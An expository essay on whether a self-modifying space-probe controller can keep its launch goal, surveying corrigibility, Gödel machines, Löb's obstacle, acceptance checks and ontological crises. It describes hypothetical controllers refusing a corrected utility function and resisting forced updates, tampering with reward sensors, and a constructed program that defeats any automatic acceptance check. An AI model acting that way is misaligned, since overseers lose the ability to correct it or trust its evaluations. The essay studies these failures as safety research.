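Some of the assumptions behind these results are doubtful for a spacecraft. Hibbard assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, but a cosmic ray can change the program by flipping a bit in the controller's memory. Everitt and colleagues consider only changes that the agent makes itself. If radiation altered the goal and error correction missed it, a realistic controller would judge the future by the altered goal. Omohundro's drive protects whatever goal the agent has at the time, so the controller would defend the altered goal as firmly as it had defended the original. It might even overwrite any surviving copies of the original goal.

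Theorem 16 also assumes that the agent knows how each of its actions will change it. The controller that lost its rule about living worlds in a botched memory repair could have had perfectly realistic motives and not known what the repair would do. Everitt and colleagues name this assumption as the next one to relax.

The guarantee applies only to situations that the agent can reach through its own choices. A policy may act badly in other situations, which matters only if the agent ends up in one. On a probe, a stuck valve could put the controller in such a situation.

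An agent can also keep its utility function but feed it false information. The chess program might tamper with the software that reports who has won. A survey controller that scored itself on reports of clean landings could switch off its microbe detector. Hibbard proposes defining utility in terms of the agent's world model instead of its raw observations. In his two small examples, such an agent does not falsify its observations, because doing so would worsen its predictions and lower its score. He says these examples do not prove the result for agents in general.

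### Refusing correction

Keeping the launch goal is good only if the goal was right. Suppose the makers defined life too narrowly, and their definition allows the controller to land on all ten planets of a system, with each landing worth 1. Earth then sends a corrected utility function that puts three of the planets off limits. The controller will make seven landings if it installs the correction and ten if it refuses, which are worth 7 and 10 by its current function. A realistic controller therefore refuses, and it also has a reason to stop anyone from forcing the correction on it.

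Everitt and colleagues list resistance to goal changes as a problem with realistic agents, which lack *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction. This resistance would defeat the software updates that Hein and Baxter hoped to send to nearby stars. According to Omohundro, a system will accept a new goal if the alternative is being shut down, but engineers four light-years away cannot make that threat.

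The makers might foresee their own mistakes and build a controller that revises its utility function as it learns more about what they wanted. If each revision replaces the old function, the same calculation applies, and a realistic controller will prefer to become one that no longer learns. A proposal by Daniel Dewey, described by Hibbard, should avoid this. The agent learns from observation how much weight to give each of several possible utility functions. The rule for combining them never changes, so the agent has no need to protect its current guess from new evidence.

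An agent that can modify itself may also stop exploring. If it always does what looks best, it can get stuck with a wrong world model, because it never tries the action that would expose the mistake. One remedy is to make it act at random now and then. But random actions usually lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove the routine that produces them. If the survey probe had instructions to aim one observation in twenty at a random spot, the controller might drop them to save effort, and never observe an unpromising patch of ice that would have shown its theory of life was wrong.

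*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes goals that give an agent no incentive to prevent an update. Its most relevant idea for a probe that builds other probes is a "recursively corrigible" goal, which accepts updates and encourages the agent to create only successors with recursively corrigible goals. The paper also tries to avoid giving the agent an incentive to change its own goal deliberately. The definition of recursive corrigibility assumes a known set of actions that would create agents without this property, and that set would be hard to specify for machines a controller might invent 5,000 years after launch. A controller that accepts updates might also accept them from anyone, so its makers would have to secure the radio link by other means.

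A controller can also lose its ability to learn without having any motive to remove it. According to *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), whether changes that look rational destroy the conditions for learning depends on capacity, roughly the range of patterns a model can fit. If an agent can redesign itself into models of unlimited capacity, good results on past data no longer guarantee good results on new data. For example, the survey controller might keep redesigning its life detector until it correctly classifies all twelve planets surveyed so far. If the final design is flexible enough to fit any twelve planets, its perfect record gives no assurance about the thirteenth. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies similar reasoning to correction, and argues that an agent that edits its own learning rules can keep performing well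 in the short term while later feedback affects it less and less.

### Small errors that grow

A perfectly rational agent would foresee such losses and avoid them, but no real controller will be perfectly rational. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) ask what happens to Theorem 16 when the agent is only almost perfectly rational.

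They consider an agent whose choices at launch are within ε of the best possible, measured in total discounted utility. Their Theorem 7 limits how much worse its policy at step t can be, on average, than the policy it started with:

loss ≤ min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1−γ)).

At launch, the agent multiplies the utility of anything that happens at step t by γᵗ⁻¹, so if its later self loses δ at that step, the loss counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ. The agent is within ε of the best, so γᵗ⁻¹δ can't be more than ε, and δ can't be more than ε/γᵗ⁻¹. δ also can't be more than 1/(1−γ), because that is all the utility there is to lose.

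With γ = 0.99, the most that an agent can lose is 100, and the bound grows like this:

| Step | Largest possible loss if ε = 0.001 | Largest possible loss if ε = 0.00001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| 501 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| 1,001 | 23 | 0.23 |
| 1,147 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,605 | 100 | 100 |

An error of one part in 100,000 of the total is enough to permit complete failure after about 1,150 steps. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy adds only 229 steps, so a controller a hundred times more accurate could still fail completely after about 1,600. If a step is a year, ruling out complete failure for 10,000 years would require an ε of about 2 × 10⁻⁴².

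Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that could lose this much. It follows a long chain of policies, each handing over to the next, which act correctly up to a certain step and wrongly forever after. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the agent can behave perfectly for 1,146 steps before it changes. Discounted to launch, everything after that point is worth less than 0.001 in total, so choosing this chain counts as a tiny mistake, although it is a total loss to anyone who still cares about the mission at step 1,147.

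The bound also limits only the average loss over everything the agent might observe, so it doesn't rule out a rare disaster. In the same example, the agent could adopt a successor that fails completely after an observation with a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring, and the expected loss would still be below 0.001. If the survey controller thought life was that rare, its error allowance would cover a successor that handled living worlds as badly as possible.

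Patience helps a great deal. If a step is a year and γ is 0.9999, an ε of 0.001 permits a loss of only about 0.003 after 10,000 years, out of a possible 10,000. But the same ε is then a hundred times smaller as a share of the total, so the controller has to choose much more accurately over a much longer future. Tětek and colleagues note that designers may introduce discounting because planning for the distant future takes too much computation.

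### Errors of knowledge

By contrast, the possible loss from mistakes about the world or the goal doesn't grow with time. Tětek and colleagues also study an agent that always makes the best choice given its information, but some of that information is slightly wrong. If its utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.2 out of 100. If instead its predicted probabilities are wrong by up to 0.001 at each step, the limit is about 18 out of 100, which is large but the same at step 10,000 as at step 1. The loss from a discount factor that is too low doesn't grow with time either.

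These losses stay constant because an agent that chooses perfectly never adopts a policy it judges to be worse. Its later selves keep choosing perfectly from the same nearly correct information, so self-modification adds nothing to the original error. If the agent's choices are also even slightly imperfect, the part of the bound that comes from them grows again.

The result requires the error in the agent's information to stay below ε in every situation it could meet. That requirement is hard to meet for a probe heading into conditions nobody planned for. For example, its definition of life could be nearly right for every planet known at launch but completely wrong for the first one it reaches.

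### How to read a worst-case bound

The growing bound for imperfect choosers doesn't give the probability that a controller will fail at step 1,147 or at any other time, and Tětek and colleagues say their results don't imply that every such agent will do this badly. The agent they construct uses its whole error allowance on one catastrophic decision about its future selves. A real controller might spread its errors over many harmless choices, and some might cancel out. Tětek and colleagues also wonder whether an agent that knew it was fallible would be more reluctant to change itself, but their model doesn't settle this.

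No much stronger guarantee can be derived from ε and γ alone, because the constructed agent comes within a factor of γ of the bound. Even if engineers showed that a controller's decisions were excellent at launch, they would have no guarantee about its goal a few thousand steps later. A thousand years of faultless service would not provide one either, since the constructed agent has exactly that record before it fails. To get a guarantee, the engineers would have to restrict how the controller can modify itself, or make it care almost as much about the distant future as about the present. The model also leaves out any outside party who could correct the agent. Tětek and colleagues treat this as a simplification to relax in later work, but it describes an interstellar probe quite well.

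## Can a controller prove that a redesign or successor keeps its goal?

Makers who wanted a stronger guarantee could use a Gödel machine, which changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Schmidhuber (2003) set out the design in *Gödel Machines* and named it after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can make statements about itself.

### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

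The machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. The machine can overwrite both, even the proof searcher.

Every proof starts from axioms, statements that the makers supply and the machine takes as given. Some describe the hardware by specifying how each instruction changes the memory. Others set out the machine's starting code, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and whatever the makers know about the environment. The rest define the utility function, for instance as the total reward the machine can expect over its remaining life, minus a penalty for the computing it uses.

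A rewrite then happens in four steps:

1. The searcher runs many short programs, each of which builds a proof line by line. A program can add only an axiom, a direct reading of the machine's memory, or a line that follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic, so no invalid step can get in.
2. One of these programs also writes a candidate replacement for the machine's software.
3. A checking routine compares the last line of the proof with a fixed pattern, the *target theorem*: u(switch to the replacement at time t) > u(carry on as before at time t).
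4. If the line matches and there is still enough time before t, the machine waits until t and hands control to the replacement, which can overwrite all the old software.

"Carrying on as before" includes searching for other replacements, so a machine that proves the target theorem has shown that switching now is better than waiting for anything it might find later. Schmidhuber concludes in Theorem 4.1 that every such rewrite is globally optimal if the axioms are consistent.

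A Gödel machine only has to prove which of the two utilities is larger, without calculating either. The proof would probably be quite easy for code that made the same decisions in half the time. The machine evaluates every change by its current goal, as do the realistic agents described by Everitt and colleagues.

### A Gödel machine on a probe

Hein and Baxter suggest a Gödel machine for the Philosopher because it could adapt its software and hardware to a new star system and even set its own goals. They reason that it switches only to versions it has proved better, so it would do at least as well as an Explorer in every environment. Schmidhuber's theorem does not support a claim this strong. The machine's proofs are about *expected* utility, calculated from its makers' axioms about the environment. If those axioms are wrong about the new star system, the machine can make a harmful change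 on the basis of a valid proof.

The proof requirement partly answers Hein and Baxter's open question of whether an AI that can modify its own utility function is safe, since the machine would have to prove that the new function served the old one. But the old function may be faulty. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. If the survey probe's success were defined that way, the controller might correctly prove that a redesign was worthwhile even if it did little except shine a lamp at the probe's own sensor to set those bits.

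A Gödel machine also has to skip improvements that it can't prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will miss many provable ones too. Schmidhuber replies that if nobody can prove a change useful, humans can't do much about it either. But engineers often adopt changes because they passed tests. Designers of current self-improving AI systems, several of which have "Gödel Machine" in their names, do the same. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), they have replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with statistical estimates and benchmark scores.

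### Löb's theorem

A different difficulty arises when a successor will make its own decisions by proof. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* describes an agent as *tiling* if it builds similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. Each parent needs reason to think its successors will keep its goal, but a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 limits the reasons it can have.

Löb's theorem applies to any consistent formal system S that includes ordinary arithmetic. It states that if S proves "if S proves A, then A is true", then S also proves A. So S can prove that it is reliable about a statement only if it can prove the statement itself.

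*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) gives the proof, which goes roughly like this. Assume S proves "if A is provable, then A". Gödel's methods let us write a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then A".

- Suppose L is provable. S can check that proof, so S can also prove that L is provable. Combined with L itself, this gives a proof of A.
- So if L is provable, A is provable, and by the assumption A is then true.
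- That conclusion is the sentence L. S has now proved L.
- Since L is provable, A follows, and S has proved A.

Suppose the survey controller may act only after proving in a formal system S that the action is safe, and it is considering building a successor with the same rule and the same S. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because the successor will visit worlds the parent knows nothing about. It knows only that S will have proved each of those actions safe. To conclude that the successor will be safe, it needs the general principle "if S proves an action safe, the action is safe". By Löb's theorem, S can establish this only for actions it can already prove safe. If S could establish the principle for every statement, it would prove every statement, including that landing in a living ocean does no harm.

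*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) illustrates the strange behaviour this restriction causes with a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The machine built the assistant to reason exactly as it does, but it cannot act on the assistant's report that an action has been proved safe. It must fetch the whole proof and check every line, even though it can predict the result. Nor can it act on its own short proof that a safety proof exists, even when the safety proof itself would be too long to write out.

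The Gödel machine does not clearly escape this problem. A replacement that kept the proof searcher would continue to rewrite itself using the same axioms. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that those axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove. This may not matter for small changes, because the machine only has to compare switching with carrying on, and the searcher is the same in both cases. It would probably matter for a successor that reasoned in a new way.

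### Trust that runs down

A controller can trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own. In one series of such systems, T₀ is the basic system, T₁ is T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. A controller using T₂₀₀ can prove that a successor using T₁₉₉ will act safely, and that successor can approve one using T₁₉₈. The two-hundredth successor uses T₀ and cannot approve any further successor that decides by proof.

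Two hundred levels would be about enough for the hardware replacements of a 10,000-year voyage. A controller that redesigned itself every day would need about 3.65 million, but the makers could easily write a larger number into the axioms. They could also start with a system that contained all the finite levels. The controller could then choose its first successor's level when building that successor, though the chain from there would still be finite.

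So running out of trust need not be a problem on a mission of limited length. The main drawback is that the probe is less able to adapt. Every successor reasons in a weaker system than its parent, and a parent can never approve a successor with stronger mathematics, even if the probe turns out to need it. The chain also depends on T₀ being sound, which no controller in it can check without assuming more than T₀.

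### Ways round the obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), and looked for systems in which trust can extend through any number of successors. One construction uses an endless sequence of systems, each of which proves that the next is consistent. Consistency is enough for trusting a successor's proof that something will *never* happen. If the claim were false, the successor's system could verify a counterexample and would therefore contradict itself. This covers the claim that the probe will never harm a living world, but not the claim that it will finish its survey. Each controller in the chain might put the survey off because it expected its successor to do it.

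In another of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions, all the controllers use the same system, which contains a symbol κ for an unspecified number of further steps. If a successor proves something about κ steps, its parent accepts it for κ − 1. A controller can then prove that things will go well for κ steps, but not that they will go well indefinitely. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say they have only partly solved the underlying puzzles, and they call their extension to agents that use probabilities very crude.

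The most obvious repair is to let the controller act on "S proves that this is safe" as well as on "this is safe". Weaver shows that this is not enough. The controller might prove that, for every n, S can prove the successor's nth landing safe, and still have no proof that all the landings are safe. Or it might prove "either this landing is safe, or S proves that it is safe" without being able to prove either half. Either result should be enough to justify landing, but the controller isn't allowed to act on either.

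Weaver's solution adds the concept of an *assertible* statement, roughly one that has a perfect rational justification. If A is true, then A is assertible, and if every case of a general statement is assertible, so is the general statement. The enlarged system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. The safety claim is therefore assertible in both of the awkward cases, and a controller permitted to act on assertible claims can go ahead. Weaver also proves that if the original system was sound, the enlarged system never shows a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible.

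But the controller then has to reason in a weaker logic. It can't assume in general that assertible statements are true, and for statements involving assertibility it must give up the law of excluded middle (either a statement or its negation holds). If the makers restored either principle, a sentence that denies its own assertibility would cause a contradiction. The makers would also have to decide before launch that "assertible" was good enough for a landing.

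Ahrenbach targets a different step in the proof of Löb's theorem, which is that whenever L is provable in S, S can prove that L is provable. The corresponding principle for agents is that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. Ahrenbach drops this principle and its counterpart for beliefs, and obtains two logics in which Löb's theorem no longer follows. The agent's knowledge is still true and its beliefs are still consistent, but it cannot always tell what it knows or believes. Ahrenbach thinks this is realistic for agents that resemble humans. The approach offers little to a controller that acts on formal proofs, because any system that includes arithmetic can check its own proofs, which restores the missing step.

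Some researchers have replaced proof with probability. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, showed in 2013 that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be right to within any margin, however small, but never exactly. Consider the sentence "the system gives this sentence a probability below 1". The system gives it a probability of 1, but is also certain that the probability is very slightly below 1. The paper proves that such an assignment exists but gives no method for computing one.

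*Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, provides an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm comes to treat its own later probabilities as reliable. If it learned that it would one day give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it would already give the statement roughly that probability. But these guarantees hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long the errors take to become small, and the published algorithm is far too slow to use. They also apply only to one algorithm running for longer, whereas a controller may replace its algorithm.

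More recent work on tiling tries to assume less about what an agent knows. A theorem from 2025 required the agent to be sure that its future self would pick the best available action. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* lets the agent be wrong about this by an amount ε, and finds that no self-modification can then look better than staying the same by more than ε. This is more encouraging than the bound of Tětek and colleagues, which grows with time, but it covers only one decision, and errors could add up over 200 rebuilds. The result also does not guarantee that an agent will tile. The agent would have to bring ε down towards zero by learning, and keep it small for every version of itself it might consider becoming.

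### Rule Zero

Eubanks reaches a pessimistic conclusion through a different argument, about prediction. He imagines an intelligent robot with a Rule Zero that forbids it to destroy itself. The robot can edit its own rules, and it may need to. People evolved a strong urge to stay alive, yet they still fall asleep at the wheel, and someone who could rewrite their own brain might sensibly fix that. The same ability would let them switch off pain or hunger permanently.

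To be sure that it would never delete Rule Zero, the robot would have to work out how it would respond to every situation it might meet. Some situations would make it change other rules, so it would also have to simulate the changed robot, any changes that robot would make, and so on. Eubanks points out that this is a form of the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A method that could determine whether any given controller would ever drop a rule would also solve Turing's problem. Given any program, one could build a controller that runs it and drops the rule only when the program stops, then apply the method to that controller. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. The same argument applies if the launch goal replaces Rule Zero.

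Eubanks then multiplies the robot's chance of survival by 1 − Ω, where Ω is the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's number for the probability that a randomly chosen program will halt. Nobody can compute Ω, so Eubanks treats it as an unknown reduction in the chance of survival of every intelligent system that can modify itself. This step is hard to accept because Ω describes programs made of random bits, and no one would choose a probe's controller that way.

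The theorems rule out only a method that works for every program. Eubanks concedes this, and quotes the computer scientist Byron Cook, who hoped for tools that could prove termination for 99.9% of the programs that people write. A probe could go further and make only changes it could analyse. If the controller couldn't prove that a loop in a proposed planning routine would end, it would reject the routine and look for one with a fixed number of repetitions. Schmidhuber makes the related point that Rice's theorem deals with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. Accepting only changes it could analyse would, however, force the controller to reject some good designs.

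### Why no automatic check is perfect

An *acceptance check* is an automatic test that decides whether a proposed change to the controller goes ahead. It might be a set of trial problems, a second AI that reviews the change, or a program that looks for proofs. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether such a check could be right every time.

They treat each version of an agent as a program and give it a true score, which may be impossible to compute. A check is *sound* if it accepts only changes that raise the true score, and *complete* if it never rejects such a change. Their Theorem 1 uses a very simple score, which is 1 if the program stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. Even for this score, no check that always reaches a decision is both sound and complete.

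The proof constructs a change that defeats the check. Let p be a current version that scores 0, and let the proposed version q contain a copy of the check. When q runs, it applies the check to the proposal to replace p with q. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the check accepts the proposal, q outputs 0 and so scores 0, which is no improvement on p. If the check rejects it, q outputs 1 and so scores 1, which means the check has turned down a real improvement.

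The argument applies to any score that depends only on how a program behaves, as long as some behaviours score higher than others. Faithfulness to a launch goal would qualify if someone could define it as such a score. Moser and colleagues also show that neither letting the check make random choices nor keeping its code secret solves the problem, although secrecy makes it harder to find the change that would defeat the check. A controller that maintained its own computers could probably read the code anyway.

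The theorem shows only that some change like q exists for every check. It doesn't show that a real controller would propose one, and Moser and colleagues stress that useful checks are still possible in restricted settings. But q is a simple model of a familiar problem, in which a system learns how its examiner works and produces whatever will pass.

Moser and colleagues add that the theorem does not cover a check that consults a human, because a human is not a program that is certain to return an answer. They see this as a reason to base decisions partly on something outside the automatic loop. The survey probe has no human within reach, so its check would have to be automatic.

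### What testing recovers, and what it misses

Suppose instead that the check has a time limit. It considers a fixed number of proposals, runs the current version and each proposal for at most T steps, and counts only answers that arrive in time. Theorem 3 shows that this check is both sound and complete for the score it measures. The program q is no longer a problem, because the check has to run each candidate for up to T steps and so takes more than T steps in total. A candidate that ran the check inside itself could not finish in time and would score 0.

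But the measured score can differ from the true one, and Proposition 2 shows how badly the two can diverge over a series of updates. Suppose the survey controller has to classify six kinds of sample, and the check allows an hour for each. At launch the controller classifies all six correctly but takes slightly more than an hour on each. Each update makes it fast enough on one more kind but causes it to misclassify another.

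| Version | Right within an hour | Right but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At launch | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After the first update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After the second update | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After the third update | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All three updates meet the check's standard, since the measured score rises each time. But the updates lose slow correct answers, which the check can't detect, and the controller ends up wrong about half the samples. Nobody has tried to deceive the check, and no program refers to itself.

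*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that modify themselves, cites evidence that the scores used to accept updates can rise while externally measured correctness falls. It also warns that when a system revises its own method of improvement, earlier test results may no longer apply.

Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests from time to time with a larger budget. With two hours per sample, the launch version would score 6 and the third update 3, so the loss would be obvious. This would help only if the probe kept the old versions and reverted to one when a test showed a loss. They don't know how quickly the true score could fall if the source of the updates learned the schedule and adapted to it. Some behaviour would also be too slow for any practical test. If the makers wanted the controller to study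 an ocean for 50 years before landing, a one-year trial could not show whether an updated version would still wait that long.

### Checks that demand a proof

The makers could instead have the check accept a change only if it comes with a proof that the change raises the true score, which is the Gödel machine's rule. Moser and colleagues confirm that such a check is sound if the proof system is sound, but show that it misses infinitely many real improvements.

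A check that accepts only changes it can prove are improvements will always miss some real ones, whichever axioms the makers choose. A computer could list every change the check would accept, by generating all possible proofs in turn and keeping the valid ones, but no computer could list all the real improvements. For a change to count as an improvement in Theorem 1, the old version must score 0, and it may score 0 because it runs for ever. Nobody can confirm that just by watching it, and no proof system covers every case.

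If the check wrongly accepts a change, the probe may lose its goal for good. If it wrongly rejects one, the probe keeps a less capable controller than it could have had. Demanding proof makes the first error less likely, but the second could also be fatal. In year 4,000, for example, the controller might need a new way to correct errors in its failing memory and find one that passes every test, but be unable to prove that it works.

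### Machine-checked proofs in 2026

Until recently, proofs about real software were too expensive for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in collaboration with the company Theorem. Claude worked on the compiled code that a processor runs, and found bugs that people had missed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the proofs' total length as 180 million lines. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote it largely on its own in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

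Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such proofs. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a proof checker, a small program that is itself verified, rejects every invalid proof, even if the AI sometimes produces nonsense. A probe could carry such a checker and use it on the proof for every redesign. This would also avoid the Löbian obstacle, because the checker would examine each proof when it arrived, so no controller would need to show in advance that its successors' proofs would be correct.

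The makers would have to protect the checker itself. It is small enough to store in many copies, but the controller would have to move it to new hardware every few decades and could break it while doing so. Before launch, the makers would also have to permanently set the checker's axioms and the exact property that each redesign must have. If the controller could change either of these, those changes would need their own check.

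The 2026 proofs established a narrow property. They cover 239 entry points, the small test programs through which testers feed data to a library, and inputs under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the program will exit normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal tests. They assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, and a chip exposed to cosmic rays for 5,000 years may not behave like that model.

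### Stating the property to prove

To prove that a successor keeps the launch goal, the makers would need formal definitions of oceans, microbes and harm, and a formal account of how the probe's sensors and thrusters relate to them. Engineers know how to write "this program never crashes" in a formal language, but that statement is only about a computer.

Designers could require the successor to have exactly the same goal file as its parent. A controller could easily prove that, but two controllers with the same file may interpret it differently. Designers could instead require the successor to make the same choice as its parent in every possible situation. That would preserve the goal, but also every mistake the parent would ever have made, and it would allow few changes other than making the code faster.

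Some useful properties lie between these two extremes. The makers could require proof that no part of the new software can write to the goal file, that the landing routine always checks the rule about living worlds, and that the thrusters cannot start a descent unless the answer is "allowed". Proofs like these are close to what Claude produced in 2026. They would have prevented the botched memory repair in which the survey probe lost its rule about living worlds.

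A proof about the probe's software would not show that the component that decides whether an action is allowed has the right idea of a living world. If that component is a neural network, nobody has formally stated what must be true of its weights for it to care about life. A proof could cover how the rest of the software uses the network's answer, but the answer itself would have to be tested. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) discusses how hard it is to prove ethical properties of AI systems and proposes estimating and minimising the probability of failure instead. Such an estimate can cover a neural network, but it depends on how closely the test cases resemble what the probe will find.

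Even a complete formal definition of life would be written in the terms of the makers' science. The checker could apply it without error for 10,000 years. If the controller's world model had stopped using those terms by then, the proofs would still be valid, but someone would have to decide how they applied to the planet below.

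## What happens to a goal when its world model is replaced?

A utility function can only score outcomes described in terms it recognises. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its makers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum world model, in which atoms are not clearly separate objects and may not appear at all. Its predictions improve, but its utility function has nothing left to score. An agent is in an *ontological crisis* when its goal uses terms that its new world model no longer contains. (An ontology, in this sense, is a model's list of what exists.)

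The survey probe could have the same trouble with life. Suppose its launch model contains organisms, each either alive or dead, and the rule against harm refers to them. After 3,000 years of research, the controller has a better theory, which describes a planet as a web of chemical reactions, some more self-sustaining than others. The theory predicts very accurately how an ocean will respond to a lander, but it has no organisms in it, so the rule no longer applies to anything. (A strange creature that the old model can describe, but the old rule doesn't clearly cover, is a separate problem.)

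The result depends on how the makers built the controller. Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, imagines a household robot that collects loose change. A prankster upgrades its world model to particle physics, the utility function receives particles instead of coins, and the program crashes. A crash would at least stop the survey probe from landing. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* warns that an AI might instead re-evaluate its preferences, and that the change might go unnoticed until it caused harm. This seems more likely if the utility function is a neural network, because a network will produce a score for almost any input, even if the input no longer means what it did in training.

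### Translating the old goal

De Blanc proposes leaving the utility function unchanged and translating the new model's states into old ones. Let O₀ be the old model, O₁ the new one, and U the utility function on O₀. If φ is a map from O₁ to O₀, then U∘φ (apply φ, then U) is a utility function on O₁. The controller predicts an outcome with the new model, uses φ to find the corresponding old state, and scores that state with U.

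The map φ can be uncertain. For example, φ might give a state in the new model a 70% chance of corresponding to a living ocean in the old model and a 30% chance of corresponding to a sterile one. If landing scores 0 on a living ocean and 1 on a sterile one, then landing in the new state scores 0.3.

To choose φ, de Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. A table Tˣ gives the probability of each move after action x, and a table A gives the probability of each reading in each state. φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have nearly identical structures, φ should match their states nearly one to one.

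The method also needs a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. De Blanc then requires each model to be able to simulate the other. The controller starts from a state in the new model, translates it into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should predict the same sensor readings:

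- φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ for every action x
- A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

### Four places that turn out to be five

De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, but it stays put if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

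The program began with random maps and improved them by small changes. The best result of ten runs was roughly this:

| Place in the new model | Corresponding place in the old model | Score for "stand at the right end" | Score for "stand in the second place" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

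The original goal carries over perfectly, so the agent should walk to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, with a less clear result. An agent told to stand in the second place from the left would get half marks for standing in the middle, because the old model doesn't determine whether the middle counts.

The right end of the corridor is an easy case because the agent can see it directly in both models. In the blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018), Bayesian Investor complains that people usually illustrate these crises with examples like this one, where the right answer is fairly obvious.

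De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the starting point. This holds for the four old places, which each return to themselves at least 85% of the time, but the new middle place does so only 28% of the time. The old model had no such place, so the translation loses most of what makes it different. A probe's most important discoveries might also have no counterpart in its old model, and a goal translated through that model could not take proper account of them.

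### Where the translation can fail

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it takes too much computation for large models. A model of a planet with 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible states, and φ needs a column for each. Even in the corridor, the program found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves even though a better map exists. A controller might settle on one of these and have no sign that its goal had changed.

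The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. De Blanc leaves the case where they are replaced to later researchers, but a probe that lasted 10,000 years would replace all of them many times.

Ignoring the names of states causes a less obvious problem. Suppose that in the old model a dormant spore and a grain of mineral look the same to the probe's sensors and respond identically to everything it can do, but the makers gave the spore a high value and the grain none. A map that swapped the two would simulate the old model just as well as the correct map, so the search could return either one. The method preserves what the old model was good at predicting, which may not include everything the probe's makers cared about.

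De Blanc suggests that programmers could specify a family of possible models and translate the goal into each before switching the agent on. They could then inspect some of the translations, but before launch they would have to include models based on the science of the year 3000.

Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies whether a good map exists at all between models much like de Blanc's, allowing the map to be wrong by up to ε in each one-step prediction. Some simple patterns of behaviour have several models with no approximate map between them. The results are better for linear models, which represent their state as a vector, and for predictive models, whose hidden state contains no information about the future beyond what the record of actions and observations already supplies. Within each of these types, every pattern of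 behaviour has a smallest model to which all the others reduce. Under some further conditions, this still holds approximately when the models behave slightly differently. Makers who expected the controller to replace its world model might therefore restrict it to linear or predictive models.

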